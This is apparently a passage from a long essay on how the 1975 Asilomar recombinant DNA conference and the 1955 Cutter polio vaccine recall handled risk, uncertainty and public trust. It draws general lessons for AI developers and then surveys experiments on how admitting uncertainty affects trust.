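The meeting took place from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. About 150 people came, around 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. Berg made the final choice of whom to invite, and nearly all of them were molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until it ended. The lawyer Harold Green recalls in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of five invited nonscientists.

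Scientists from some relevant fields were also scarce. Most molecular biologists had little training in how germs spread. When a panel presented its safety proposals, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked for a show of hands from members who had worked with organisms that could cause an epidemic. The members admitted rather sheepishly that they had too little experience. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later said that ecologists with a global point of view were missing.

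Nobody at the conference represented the people who lived near the laboratories or the technicians who would do much of the work. The group Science for the People sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and asking them to continue the moratorium until the public had a say. The organizers handed out copies, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

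The organizers also left out two large subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the technique for weapons. This limited the meeting to questions that biologists could hope to answer in four days. As a result, the conference dealt much more with how to do the research safely than with whether to do it or who should decide.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers asked who should decide. Alexander Capron told the scientists that weighing the risks of their experiments against the benefits was "a social decision" that they were not competent to make. Roger Dworkin described how an injured worker might sue them. Berg later said the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". Fredrickson thinks the panel made the scientists unite to settle the matter themselves before anyone else could.

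The organizers stayed up most of the night writing a statement. The next morning the participants agreed overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. They then approved the statement as a whole, with four or five voting against. The opponents included Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new technique with Boyer, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Both had signed the 1974 letter, but Watson now wanted to end the moratorium without detailed restrictions.

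### Matching containment to risk

The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments by estimated risk and assigned each group a matching level of containment. Physical containment meant keeping the organisms in the laboratory. Biological containment meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive if they escaped.

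| Estimated risk | Example | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking | No special strain |
| Low | DNA from cold-blooded animals, if it makes nothing dangerous | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access | The safest strain available |
| Moderate | Unsorted DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, safety cabinets, air pressure kept low so that air flows in | Strains that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
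| High | Any organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, filtered or burned exhaust air | Strains rigorously tested for this |

The statement put off some experiments altogether, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

Two kinds of containment are much better than one because their failure rates multiply. Suppose a laboratory spills a drop of culture containing 50 million bacteria. NIH's 1976 rules required that no more than one in 100 million bacteria of the weakened strains be able to maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. At that rate, an average of half a bacterium would survive per spill. Some spills would leave more than one survivor and most would leave none, so the chance that a spill leaves any survivors is 1 − e^(−0.5),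 or about 39%. A ten-liter vat with a billion bacteria per milliliter holds 10 trillion, and about 100,000 would survive if it all went down the drain, which is one reason to treat large volumes as a separate danger.

As with reactor parts, the multiplication is valid only if the two barriers fail independently. A careless laboratory might both spill its cultures and let a hardier strain contaminate the weakened one. Berg and colleagues told researchers to test the weakened strains rigorously before relying on them.

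In the statement, the scientists also acknowledged how little they knew. They described the first estimates of risk as "difficult and intuitive" and listed basic questions that nobody had studied, such as how long laboratory bacteria survived outdoors. They called the risk categories "interim assignments" that would be revised up or down with experience. Protection was to be strictest at the beginning, and they expected that many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious or less likely than they feared.

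The statement therefore warned of a hazard and said that the warning might be wrong. Southwood's committee also said in its 1989 report on BSE what would follow if it was mistaken, but ministers soon stopped repeating that part. In the recombinant DNA case, the doubt survived because it was part of the rules scientists had to follow in their work.

### Cambridge holds its own hearing

NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. Writing full guidelines took another 16 months, and Fredrickson, by then NIH director, issued them on June 23, 1976. He chose guidelines over a law partly because they were easier to revise. They bound NIH-funded scientists, and other federal agencies adopted them, but companies mostly followed them by choice. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency that paid for the research had a conflict of interest in regulating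 it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The Atomic Energy Commission and Britain's agriculture ministry had combined similar roles.

That same evening, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a containment laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had been asking reporters whether the scientists might make an incurable disease or a monster. At the hearing, which lasted until one in the morning, he also argued more seriously that the public should take a major part in the debate because the research would affect everyone in the city, whether it did good or harm. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month halt and set up a review board of local residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

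The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony and visited laboratories at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. The council adopted the recommendations unanimously in February 1977. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, credit the process with building public trust and helping to make Cambridge a center of the biotechnology industry. The industry might have come anyway, since Harvard and MIT were there. But the board shows that people with no background in biology could study the subject for a few months and reach a decision that the scientists could accept.

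Scientists with doubts did not always feel free to express them. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that junior faculty who objected to their senior colleagues' research were putting their careers at risk. Ursula Goodenough, a Harvard biologist, dropped out of the controversy and said that "all of us were feeling very pressured". The newspaper plainly sided with the critics, but Goodenough was describing her own experience. An outsider who heard most biologists agree that the work was safe could not know how many others had kept quiet.

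Several other cities held debates, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, none of which passed. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission with a majority of nonscientists. Berg, who had started the process, now spent much of his time arguing against such laws.

### Could the gut bacterium become dangerous?

Meanwhile, researchers were learning more about K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that almost everyone was using. Doctors had taken it from a Stanford patient in the 1920s, and it had lived in laboratories ever since. Anderson and a colleague had brought evidence to Asilomar that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the conference moved too fast for participants to absorb it.

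In June 1977 NIH held a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and this time it invited specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria. They agreed that K-12 could not settle in a healthy human gut and that adding a bit of foreign DNA would not turn it into an epidemic germ. Causing disease takes many genes working together, and K-12 had lost several abilities that a wild strain needs. They were less sure whether K-12 might pass a harmful gene to hardier bacteria before it died.

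NIH also tested the cancer-virus scenario directly. A team led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe spliced the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumors, into K-12 to see whether the bacteria could deliver a working virus to an animal. Polyoma suited the test because a very small dose infects a mouse, which then makes antibodies that researchers can detect.

Live bacteria carrying the viral DNA on a plasmid did not infect the mice, whether eaten or injected. The viral genome is a ring, which researchers have to cut open to splice into a plasmid, and plasmids with one copy were harmless unless someone cut the viral DNA out again. Two copies joined end to end contain one unbroken genome. When the team put such a pair into a virus that grows in bacteria and injected it, some mice became infected, though far less readily than from polyoma itself.

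The team concluded that the virus's DNA was much less dangerous in K-12 than in the virus itself. Critics replied that the experiments had also found a new route by which polyoma could infect a mouse, since bacterial viruses do not normally carry polyoma DNA. Both points are fair. The result was reassuring about accidents with the ordinary laboratory strain, but it did not show that every such combination was harmless.

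The choice of strain caused a longer argument. The historian Susan Wright found a transcript of the 1976 meeting at which NIH virologists planned the test, and the environmental writer Donella Meadows summarized Wright's findings in a column for Grist. Some at the meeting thought a bacterium able to thrive in the animals would be a better scientific test, but worried about the political effect of a bad result. One said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology," and added that a lot of science was at stake.

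This is damaging evidence about motives, but Meadows goes too far when she calls the test fudged. Laboratories were using K-12, so it was reasonable to find out whether that strain was safe. Testing a wild strain would have addressed the harder question of what might happen if the foreign DNA moved into tougher bacteria. NIH needed both answers before telling the public that gene splicing in general was safe. Meadows also writes that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal, but *Science* published the mouse experiments, including the infections, in March 1979.

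Rowe, who helped lead the tests, also sat on the NIH advisory committee. The Harvard Crimson quoted him in 1977 on why young geneticists needed this research for their careers: "You're dead if you don't do it." This does not discredit his data, which others could check, but an outsider could reasonably have asked for a test designed by people with less at stake.

### The rules come down

NIH first relaxed its guidelines significantly at the end of 1978, mainly for experiments with *E. coli*, and then revised them about every three months. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Distillations says the guidelines became voluntary in 1981, but NIH kept them as a condition of its grants, and the National Library of Medicine describes them as still in force decades later. By 2015, according to Grace, they placed few constraints on research.

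Not everyone agreed that the evidence justified this. In December 1979 one member of the advisory committee told Fredrickson that supposedly disabled bacteria had survived in people at higher levels than predicted. He also complained that nobody had done the transfer tests with wild strains that an NIH conference had recommended that August, but NIH went ahead.

In February 1978, Berg drafted a public revision of his 1974 letter. He wrote that scientists had completed more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and seen "no indication of harm to humans or the environment", which had "strikingly altered our assessment". This record alone was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 250 harmless studies could rule out only a rate of harm above about 1.2% per study. At that rate, about 12 of the more than 1,000 such projects NIH was funding two years later could still have caused harm.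 Scientists had also done the studies under containment, so the results were little guide to what would happen without it.

Berg also cited what biologists had learned about K-12 and the growing evidence that bacteria pick up foreign genes in nature, which were better reasons for changing his mind. But the same draft argued that Congress should pass no special law. A reader might well have wondered whether he was reporting a change in the evidence or arguing against regulation, and he was probably doing both. Berg never published the draft, because Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill and the pressure for a law faded.

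Planned review made these changes much easier to explain. Scientists had called the risk levels provisional in their 1975 statement, so they could lower them without seeming to break a promise. British ministers, by contrast, had called beef perfectly safe, so any new precaution suggested that they had been wrong. Fredrickson also opened the advisory committee's meetings to the public and published records of the debate, and from 1978 the committee had lay members and a former congressman as its chairman. He had feared that laypeople would not follow the science, but he later decided that they had helped to calm things down.

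The review process never had to make a hard decision, though, because every major revision eased restrictions on the scientists who were asking for it. If the polyoma mice had sickened after eating the bacteria, NIH would have had to stop hundreds of projects and tell a frightened city that its fears were justified. The transcript Wright found suggests that some virologists dreaded this enough to prefer a gentler test. The case shows that experts can openly admit overestimating a risk, but it is little evidence of whether the same committee would have admitted underestimating one.

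### Did they regret speaking out?

Watson almost immediately regretted signing the letter calling for a moratorium. He called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and himself a "jackass" for signing. In 1977 he compared the affair to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s.

Berg took longer to decide. In March 1977 a television interviewer asked whether he would do it again, and he replied that it had been right at the time but he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over. He told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous". In later life he was proud of Asilomar but still thought he and his colleagues had been amateurs who "bungled things". David Baltimore, who signed the letter and helped run the conference, eventually concluded that "things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did".

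The letter was not a mistake, although Watson was right that the hazard turned out to be far smaller than it implied. Nobody could have known this in 1974, and only about seven months later the Asilomar meeting agreed that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards, though it kept the most dangerous experiments on hold. The rules that followed delayed research more, because some researchers had to wait for special laboratories. But Grace notes that Berg and others have counted better laboratory safety among Asilomar's main benefits, and researchers who stopped sucking germs up a pipette by mouth were safer whether or not gene splicing was dangerous.

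Baltimore's claim is harder to assess. Without the letter, Congress and the cities might have heard about gene splicing from its opponents and passed harsher laws. They might also have taken much less notice, because the scientists' own warning made the subject famous.

### Responsible self-government, or keeping control

Admirers of Asilomar see experts who noticed a possible danger before anyone was hurt, put public safety ahead of their own research, and adjusted their rules as they learned more. They can point out that no epidemic followed and that politicians eventually left the rules to NIH.

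Critics of Asilomar reply that the scientists first defined the problem as one that only they could solve. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the important legacy of the "near-mythic" meeting is an approach to scientific self-regulation, not the particular rules. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, makes a similar case with Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They want scientists to stop treating "Asilomar-in-memory" as a model, and to ask who gets to imagine the future, who benefits, and who has reason to trust whom. They see the later fight over genetically modified (GM) crops as the public reopening questions that Asilomar had closed.

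Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, examines why Britain and the United States imposed controls and then dropped them. She gives much more weight to scientists' wish to be left alone and governments' hopes for a new industry than to the science. She thinks science alone doesn't explain what happened, since much uncertainty remained when the controls were lifted.

The critics are right about what the conference left out, and the lawyers told the scientists much the same at the time. The 1975 statement did mention that large-scale use in industry and agriculture might create serious problems, and it called for research before that happened. But its whole scheme depended on containing the organisms, so it offered little guidance once people wanted to release them. In 1983 NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. The campaigner Jeremy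 Rifkin challenged the approval in court, and the first such tests did not take place until 1987.

Whether Asilomar caused the later hostility to GM food is much less clear. European biologists worked under similar rules, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that a European organization of molecular biologists helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. If the narrow agenda of 1975 had been the main cause, Americans should have rejected GM food too, but most bought it with little protest. Brandt (2025) explains in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* that West Germans had been arguing about the new biology since the 1960s, partly because of Nazi eugenics. Their objections were older than Asilomar, so a broader meeting might have aired them sooner without resolving them.

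Neither admirers nor critics have much evidence about public opinion, and neither group relies on polls that tracked trust in biologists over the ten years after 1973. The issue of *Science* that printed the 1973 letter to the academy also carried an editorial by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni about a recent poll on attitudes to institutions. He concluded that friends of science had no grounds for "hysterical alarm". The poll gives a rough idea of public attitudes before the controversy, but it was not about gene splicing.

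Both sides therefore argue from what people did. Congress lost interest, Cambridge let the laboratories open, and investors doubled the share price of Genentech, Boyer's company, on its first day of trading in 1980. This fits the view that admitting an exaggerated fear did the biologists no lasting harm. But people may have stopped paying attention when nothing happened, rather than come to trust the experts more. The Cambridge board is the best evidence that trust was earned in Cambridge, and that trust came from questions outsiders asked after Asilomar. Jasanoff and her colleagues also argue that people should have a say in decisions that affect them even if they would have trusted the experts, and no poll could refute that argument.

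### The 2025 anniversary meeting

In February 2025, more than 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for a conference organized by the historian Luis Campos and others. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that they included social scientists, regulators, artists and 60 younger "next-generation leaders". Campos told them that people remember the 1975 conference as a model of ethical self-government, a needless disruption of good science, or an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

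The organizers included much of what the 1975 meeting had excluded, with working groups on biological weapons and on releasing engineered organisms into bodies and the environment. Some participants discussed safety levels for open fields and water, modeled on those for laboratories, but they spent more time on how to make such decisions than on what the levels should be. Joff Silberg, a biologist at Rice University, said that some people were frustrated they had not got further, though he thought of the meeting as "the first leg of a relay race". In 1975 a much narrower group had produced usable rules in four days. The later, broader group had a better claim to speak for other people but found it harder to agree.

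### What carries over to AI

Several writers have compared Asilomar with artificial intelligence. Grace did so in 2015, when she thought AI researchers rarely led efforts to deal with AI risk. That view is out of date, because leading researchers and the heads of AI companies have since issued warnings. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by experts is not enough, and that governments need wide participation and repeated reviews.

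The 1975 statement identified which estimates were guesses, listed the missing research, and matched each level of estimated risk to a specific precaution. This way of handling ignorance is the most useful thing to copy, and AI developers can do all of it without knowing how dangerous their models are.

Money is a bigger obstacle for AI. Recombinant DNA had already attracted some commercial interest by 1975. Cohen and Boyer had applied for a patent the year before, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes an early tension between safety and business. But there was no industry yet, and most of the scientists depended on grants that one public agency, NIH, could cut off. Companies build the leading AI models, largely with private money, and no funder has as much power over them as NIH had over Berg and his colleagues. A company that pauses may also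 lose customers to one that doesn't.

Containment is also much harder to define for AI. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, argues that the Asilomar moratorium succeeded because of its particular containment strategy, which would not work for editing human embryos. That strategy fits AI only in part. A developer can test a model on isolated computers, which is like physical containment, and can try to train it without dangerous knowledge, which is a little like using a weakened strain of bacteria. But companies build models for millions of people to use. Offering a model to the public is closer to spraying bacteria on a field than to growing them in a flask, and the scientists at Asilomar said very little about that kind of release.

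Reassuring results about AI will also go out of date faster. Biologists could use K-12 for decades, so what they learned about it in 1977 was still true in 1980. AI developers replace their models with more capable ones every few months, so a test that showed last year's model was harmless may be weak evidence that this year's is. NIH could relax its strict early rules as evidence accumulated about the same organism, but an AI developer that followed the same schedule might relax its rules just as its models became more dangerous.

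## The 1955 polio vaccine: a failed assurance followed by a public halt

In the spring of 1955, American health officials had to tell the public that they had underestimated a danger, which the biologists at Asilomar never had to do. Two weeks after the officials licensed the first polio vaccine, some of it gave children polio. They had one company's vaccine withdrawn within two days of the first report and stopped the whole program ten days later. Most parents of eligible children still expected to use the vaccine that summer, so a wrong assurance does not always destroy trust.

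Polio is a viral infection that is usually mild but sometimes paralyzes or kills. Jonas Salk's vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers had treated with formaldehyde so that it could no longer infect anyone but would still prompt the body to make antibodies. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, ran a large trial of the vaccine in 1954.

### What the 1954 trial had tested

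According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), two of the first six lots of vaccine for the trial failed the government's safety tests, and two more failed the manufacturer's, because they contained live virus. The foundation postponed the trial for four weeks. After later batches passed, its advisers said that any remaining infectious activity was too low for practicable laboratory tests to measure. They were careful to claim only that the tests could find nothing.

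The trial went well. Time reported that only 71 cases of paralytic polio had followed more than 400,000 injections, and that the vaccine had caused none of them. But the foundation had used vaccine from only two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter Laboratories of California had also made lots that passed the tests, but the foundation did not use them. Three laboratories (the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's) had tested the trial vaccine before any child received it.

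In 1955 the government licensed six companies and released most lots of vaccine after reading the manufacturers' records. It completed its own tissue-culture tests for live virus on about half the lots, and monkey tests on only six lots. The trial was therefore good evidence about two companies' vaccine after three rounds of testing, but much weaker evidence about the vaccine most children were about to get.

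### From license to halt

| 1955 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 12 | Thomas Francis, who evaluated the trial, announces that the vaccine works. Oveta Culp Hobby, the health secretary, licenses six manufacturers the same day. |
| April 12–13 | The government releases 13 lots, four of them Cutter's. |
| April 25 | Officials hear of a Chicago child paralyzed about a week after an injection of Cutter vaccine. |
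| April 26 | Five similar reports arrive from California. |
| April 27 | Surgeon General Leonard Scheele asks Cutter to recall its vaccine. Cutter notifies its distributors within an hour. |
| April 28 | The Public Health Service sets up a national unit to investigate every polio case. |
| April 29–30 | Outside experts support the recall but advise continuing with other companies' vaccine. The government stops releasing new lots. |
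| May 7 | Scheele recommends suspending all polio vaccination. |
| May 13–15 | The government clears some Parke Davis and Lilly vaccine again. |
| May 27 | Officials announce stricter tests and warn that they will slow production. |
| June 10 | The Public Health Service publishes its technical report. |
| August 25 | It publishes its report on Cutter. |

Some vaccinated children would have caught polio anyway, so investigators had to rule out coincidence. In the school clinics that used Cutter vaccine, they counted 35 cases, compared with about 5 expected from earlier years. Paralysis usually began one to two weeks after the injection, and in 43 of the 55 cases with full records it began in the injected limb. Monkeys injected with live virus showed the same pattern.

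Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, gave the unit's count as of late October:

| | Cases | Paralyzed | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people | 79 | 61 | 5 |
| Their families | 105 | 80 | 4 |
| Others in the community | 20 | 17 | 2 |
| Total | 204 | 158 | 11 |

More than half of the victims had never been vaccinated, and most of them caught the virus from a vaccinated child at home. Later counts differ slightly; *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives 164 people severely paralyzed and 10 dead. Estimates of mild infections are much less certain, ranging from 40,000 in Past Daily's *The Polio Scandal* to 70,000 in *Vaccine Hesitancy*.

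### How live virus got past the tests

If formaldehyde destroys a constant fraction of the virus each day, a manufacturer can measure the decline for a few days and calculate when practically none will be left. But companies often found live virus after that date. Roos explains in an article for History.com that clumped proteins in the vaccine kept the formaldehyde from reaching all of the virus. The forecast for Cumbrian sheep failed for a similar reason, since the scientists had correctly calculated a decline for conditions that did not hold.

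Even if clumps protect very few virus particles from the formaldehyde, a lot can contain live virus and still pass a safety test. Suppose that a dose of one cubic centimeter starts with 10 million virus particles, and that clumps protect one particle in a billion. However long the treatment lasts, about one dose in 100 will contain a live particle. The lots that the government released in April averaged about 260,000 cubic centimeters, so a lot of that size would include about 2,600 contaminated doses. If the company tests 100 cubic centimeters, the chance that its sample contains no live virus is e⁻¹, or about 37%. These figures are illustrative, and real tests could also miss virus that was in the sample.

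A second problem was that manufacturers had to submit records only for the lots they wanted to sell, not for those they had discarded. If a test misses 37% of contaminated lots, a company that has discarded five of them has probably passed about three more. Government reviewers would see the same clean records from that company as from one that had never made a contaminated lot. Officials learned about the discarded lots on May 5 and 6, when they asked all six companies for their full manufacturing history. The next day Scheele recommended the suspension.

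Time's *Cutter Verdict* summarizes the August report. Six of Cutter's 17 lots had caused an abnormal number of polio cases, and laboratories found live virus in three of the six. The Public Health Service blamed inadequate inactivation and said that "fundamental weaknesses" in its own safety tests had let the virus through.

### Where officials hedged

On April 28, a day after asking for the recall, Scheele repeated in a press release that the recall "does not imply that there is any correlation" between the vaccine and the disease. The Communicable Disease Center's *Poliomyelitis Surveillance Report Number 1* (1955) reprints this release. But the Public Health Service later explained that it had acted because the timing of the cases and the site of the paralysis were presumptive evidence of such a link.

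He also said that polio levels across the nation were not unusual, but looking at the whole nation was a poor way to find an outbreak confined to a few places. Idaho typically had about 11 cases between April and June, but in 1955 it had 88. Scheele could have said, "Six children have become ill after receiving Cutter's vaccine. We suspect the vaccine, so nobody should use it until we know more."

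Doctors kept using the other companies' vaccine for ten more days. Most of it turned out to be safe, but officials did not know that on April 27. During this period the surveillance unit sent daily figures to state health officers, on the understanding that only the Surgeon General's office would release the national data to the public.

Officials were also slow to speak firmly about a second company, Wyeth. School clinics using its vaccine had 11 polio cases, when earlier years suggested about 2. Even if 6 had been expected, chance would produce 11 or more only about 4% of the time. The Public Health Service disclosed the figures in June but called them too small for a firm conclusion. It also reported that Wyeth had withdrawn the rest of one lot. In August Langmuir and his colleagues wrote a fuller analysis, *The Wyeth Problem* (1955), and marked it "not for publication". In November they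 told a public health conference that they strongly suspected the cases were not a coincidence, although no laboratory had found live virus in the lot.

The government did take responsibility in other ways. Hobby and William Sebrell, the director of the National Institutes of Health, both stepped down. Past Daily reports that Sebrell had ignored warnings about a contaminated Cutter batch. That would have been a much worse failure than trusting a weak test, but the agency's calendar lists no such warning in 1955.

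Manufacturers now had to test larger samples at two stages of production and send samples of every batch to the government. The agency also put its own scientists in their factories and made its safety requirements, previously only guides, mandatory. Brandt (1978) argues in *Polio Politics* that the government had lacked the legal and institutional means to assure the vaccine's safety. Scheele's wording fits this argument, since he "requested" the recall and "recommended" the suspension.

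### Did parents stop trusting the vaccine?

Gallup's *New Vaccines Not Wildly Popular* reports that in 1954, 60% of Americans were willing to take the vaccine and 31% were not. In April 1955, as vaccination began, 84% of parents planned to have their children vaccinated and 5% did not, according to *More complicated than I thought, part 2* (2021). The share planning to vaccinate fell after the recall and then partly recovered, but in January 1956 it was still below the April level.

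The most detailed evidence comes from NORC's *Public Attitudes Toward Polio Vaccine* (1956), a national survey of more than 2,300 adults in the summer of 1955. About 17% of parents gave doubts or fears about the vaccine as a reason for not expecting to use it that year, but only 8% seemed to have no faith in it. Fear declined steadily between June and August. Among parents of children aged six to nine, the main group eligible for shots, 59% said before mid-July that their children had had a shot or were expected to get one, and 72% said so afterward.

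These numbers probably understate the worry, because parents who expected to go ahead did not have to explain their feelings. The people NORC interviewed late in the summer were also more likely to live in big cities. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the memories of Neal Nathanson, one of the investigators. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* describes a public panic, and in it he recalls people asking how they could know that any other vaccine was safe. Some people certainly asked this, but most parents were calmer.

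A Gallup survey in January 1957 found that around three-quarters of adults approved of the vaccine without reservation and no more than 2% disapproved. *More complicated than I thought, part 3* (2021) points out that many of those who approved had still not been vaccinated. Even among people who did not plan to get the vaccine, 73% thought that all young adults should. Two years later, in The Washburn Review's *People fail to take Salk vaccine shots*, the head of the foundation complained that 98 million Americans had not had a single shot while surplus vaccine spoiled. The low uptake was a serious public health problem, but it looks more like procrastination than distrust.

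Trust in the vaccine weakened for some months and then largely recovered. Nobody seems to have polled people on whether they thought the Public Health Service had been honest, so trust in officials may have followed a different course. *Vaccine Hesitancy* claims that the incident helped lead to later distrust of the drug industry. That may be true in the long run, but polls from the 1950s offer little support for it.

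The halt also left millions of children unprotected, with 6.5 million vaccinated by late August instead of the planned 20 million. Langmuir and colleagues collected early results from 11 states and New York City, where the median difference between unvaccinated and vaccinated children was about 13 cases of paralysis per 100,000. Among the 13.5 million children who missed out, that rate implies roughly 1,800 additional cases, more than ten times the number linked to Cutter. The halt probably led to fewer additional cases than that, because many of those children would have been vaccinated too late in the season to benefit, and because continuing with the old tests might have caused another outbreak. Massachusetts closed its program and did not reopen it that year. According to What It Means to Be American, about 4,000 people there caught polio that summer and 1,700 were paralyzed, though vaccinating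 two school grades could have prevented only some of those cases.

### Why trust survived

The speed of the recall probably helped. British ministers defended beef for years after experts had told them a risk could not be ruled out, while Scheele withdrew the vaccine before he would admit to suspecting it. But he could move quickly because paralysis is hard to miss and appeared within days. BSE took years to cause symptoms in people, so even a very alert government would have had no human cases to react to.

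Parents also had a strong reason to want the vaccine. They knew what polio did to children and had just heard that a large trial had found a way to prevent it. KFF Health News contrasts the ovation for the polio vaccine with the indifference to the measles vaccine, which prevented a disease many parents remembered having. Parents who refused the Salk vaccine had no other protection for their children, whereas shoppers who stopped trusting beef in 1996 could eat chicken. The benefits seen in 1955 cannot explain that summer's calm, because Langmuir and colleagues did not present them until November.

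It is less clear that having one company to blame helped. When NORC asked who was responsible for the difficulty and delay in getting the vaccine to people, only 6% blamed Cutter and 9% blamed the government. About a third of the public blamed somebody, often an unnamed "they". The question was about delay rather than contamination, so it may have missed some anger at Cutter. Knowing that the bad vaccine had come from elsewhere may still have reassured parents whose children had received Lilly's vaccine. If so, they were somewhat too reassured, because other companies had also had trouble killing the virus. Parents who blamed someone were about as likely to expect vaccination as those who didn't, so anger did not keep people away.

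The historian David Oshinsky, in NPR's *U.S. Vaccine Hesitancy Is Nothing New*, calls this period the high point of American respect for scientific discovery. That respect probably gave officials more time, but newspapers also protected them. *More complicated than I thought, part 3* found that The New York Times played down the concerns that spring. When California's medical association almost completely condemned the handling of the program, the Times gave it five sentences. Some of the public's trust may therefore have depended on people not hearing how badly the government had done.

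All of these conditions were present at once, so we cannot tell from this case how much each one mattered. Experiments on vaccine communication can vary them separately. I would rank fear of polio and the quick recall first, but other readers of the same polls could reasonably disagree.

### What AI developers could copy

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in minutes, while Cutter had to collect vials from across the country. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so testing before release matters even more for models with downloadable weights.

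Developers could also avoid the mistake with the discarded lots by reporting how many earlier versions failed, how they failed, and how often their tests miss a problem that researchers have planted. A company that publishes only the final, successful safety test of the version it releases gives outsiders the same kind of record that Cutter gave the government.

Developers cannot provide an independent investigator on their own. A developer can invite outsiders in and promise not to control what they publish, but only a government or an industry-wide body can demand records from its competitors. The Public Health Service could compare six manufacturers and publish an account that embarrassed both Cutter and itself.

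Other conditions are mostly beyond a company's control. Many people find AI useful, but few see it as their only protection against a disease that might paralyze their child. Some AI failures are easy to trace, but others, such as a gradual effect on what people believe, leave no evidence of their cause as clear as paralysis in the injected arm. And no company can count on the deference that Scheele enjoyed. If an AI developer withdrew a model while denying that it suspected a problem, reporters would probably ask about the contradiction the same day.

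## What experiments show about error, admitted uncertainty and trust

Researchers can't rerun the 1955 recall at a slower pace or with a less frightening disease to see how trust would have changed, but they can test the wording of an announcement on a small scale. They write two versions, one of which admits uncertainty, randomly assign each reader to one of them, and ask how much the reader trusts it. If the groups are large and their answers clearly differ, the wording is almost certainly the reason.

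Many of these researchers measure trust in a message separately from trust in its source. For example, someone who learns that an unemployment figure is approximate may rely on it less without losing trust in the statisticians. An agency that regularly reports to the public should care more about whether people trust it than whether they trust any single figure.

### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

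In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 college students to imagine 45 pieces of news about a nuclear power plant near their homes and to rate how much each would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much stronger effect than good news. The only good news with a large effect was that local citizens and environmentalists would sit on an advisory board with the legal power to shut the plant down.

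*The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), a review of the later debate, attributes this result to what other researchers called a negativity bias. But some of the asymmetry is good reasoning. For someone who accepted the 1975 reactor study's error bounds, another 400 reactor-years without a meltdown would lower the estimated risk by only 5%, while one meltdown in the same period would multiply it by about two and a half. Accidents are rare, so one accident is much stronger evidence than one year without one. Similarly, even habitual liars tell the truth most of the time, so one proven lie is stronger evidence about a speaker's honesty than a dozen true statements.

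Later studies found the same asymmetry but also found that it depends on what people already think. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that bad news had a larger effect than good news. The survey suggested that this was partly because many Britons already disliked the technology and interpreted the news in line with that attitude. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, about the nuclear industry and the food supply, in which both the kind of news and people's initial trust in the industry made a difference.

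So a trusted speaker can probably keep people's trust after some bad news, but good news does little to make people trust a speaker they already distrust. The Cumbrian farmers, for example, interpreted the caesium forecast in light of the 1957 fire. However, Slovic's students were only predicting how they would react to imaginary events, and people are not always good at that.

### Ranges and vague warnings

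Many experts avoid admitting uncertainty because they expect it to make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that tested this expectation. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another read the figure and a range, 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read the figure and a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

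On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 when it was given alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. Trust in the people who wrote the report averaged 4.6 with or without the range, and 4.2 with the vague sentence.

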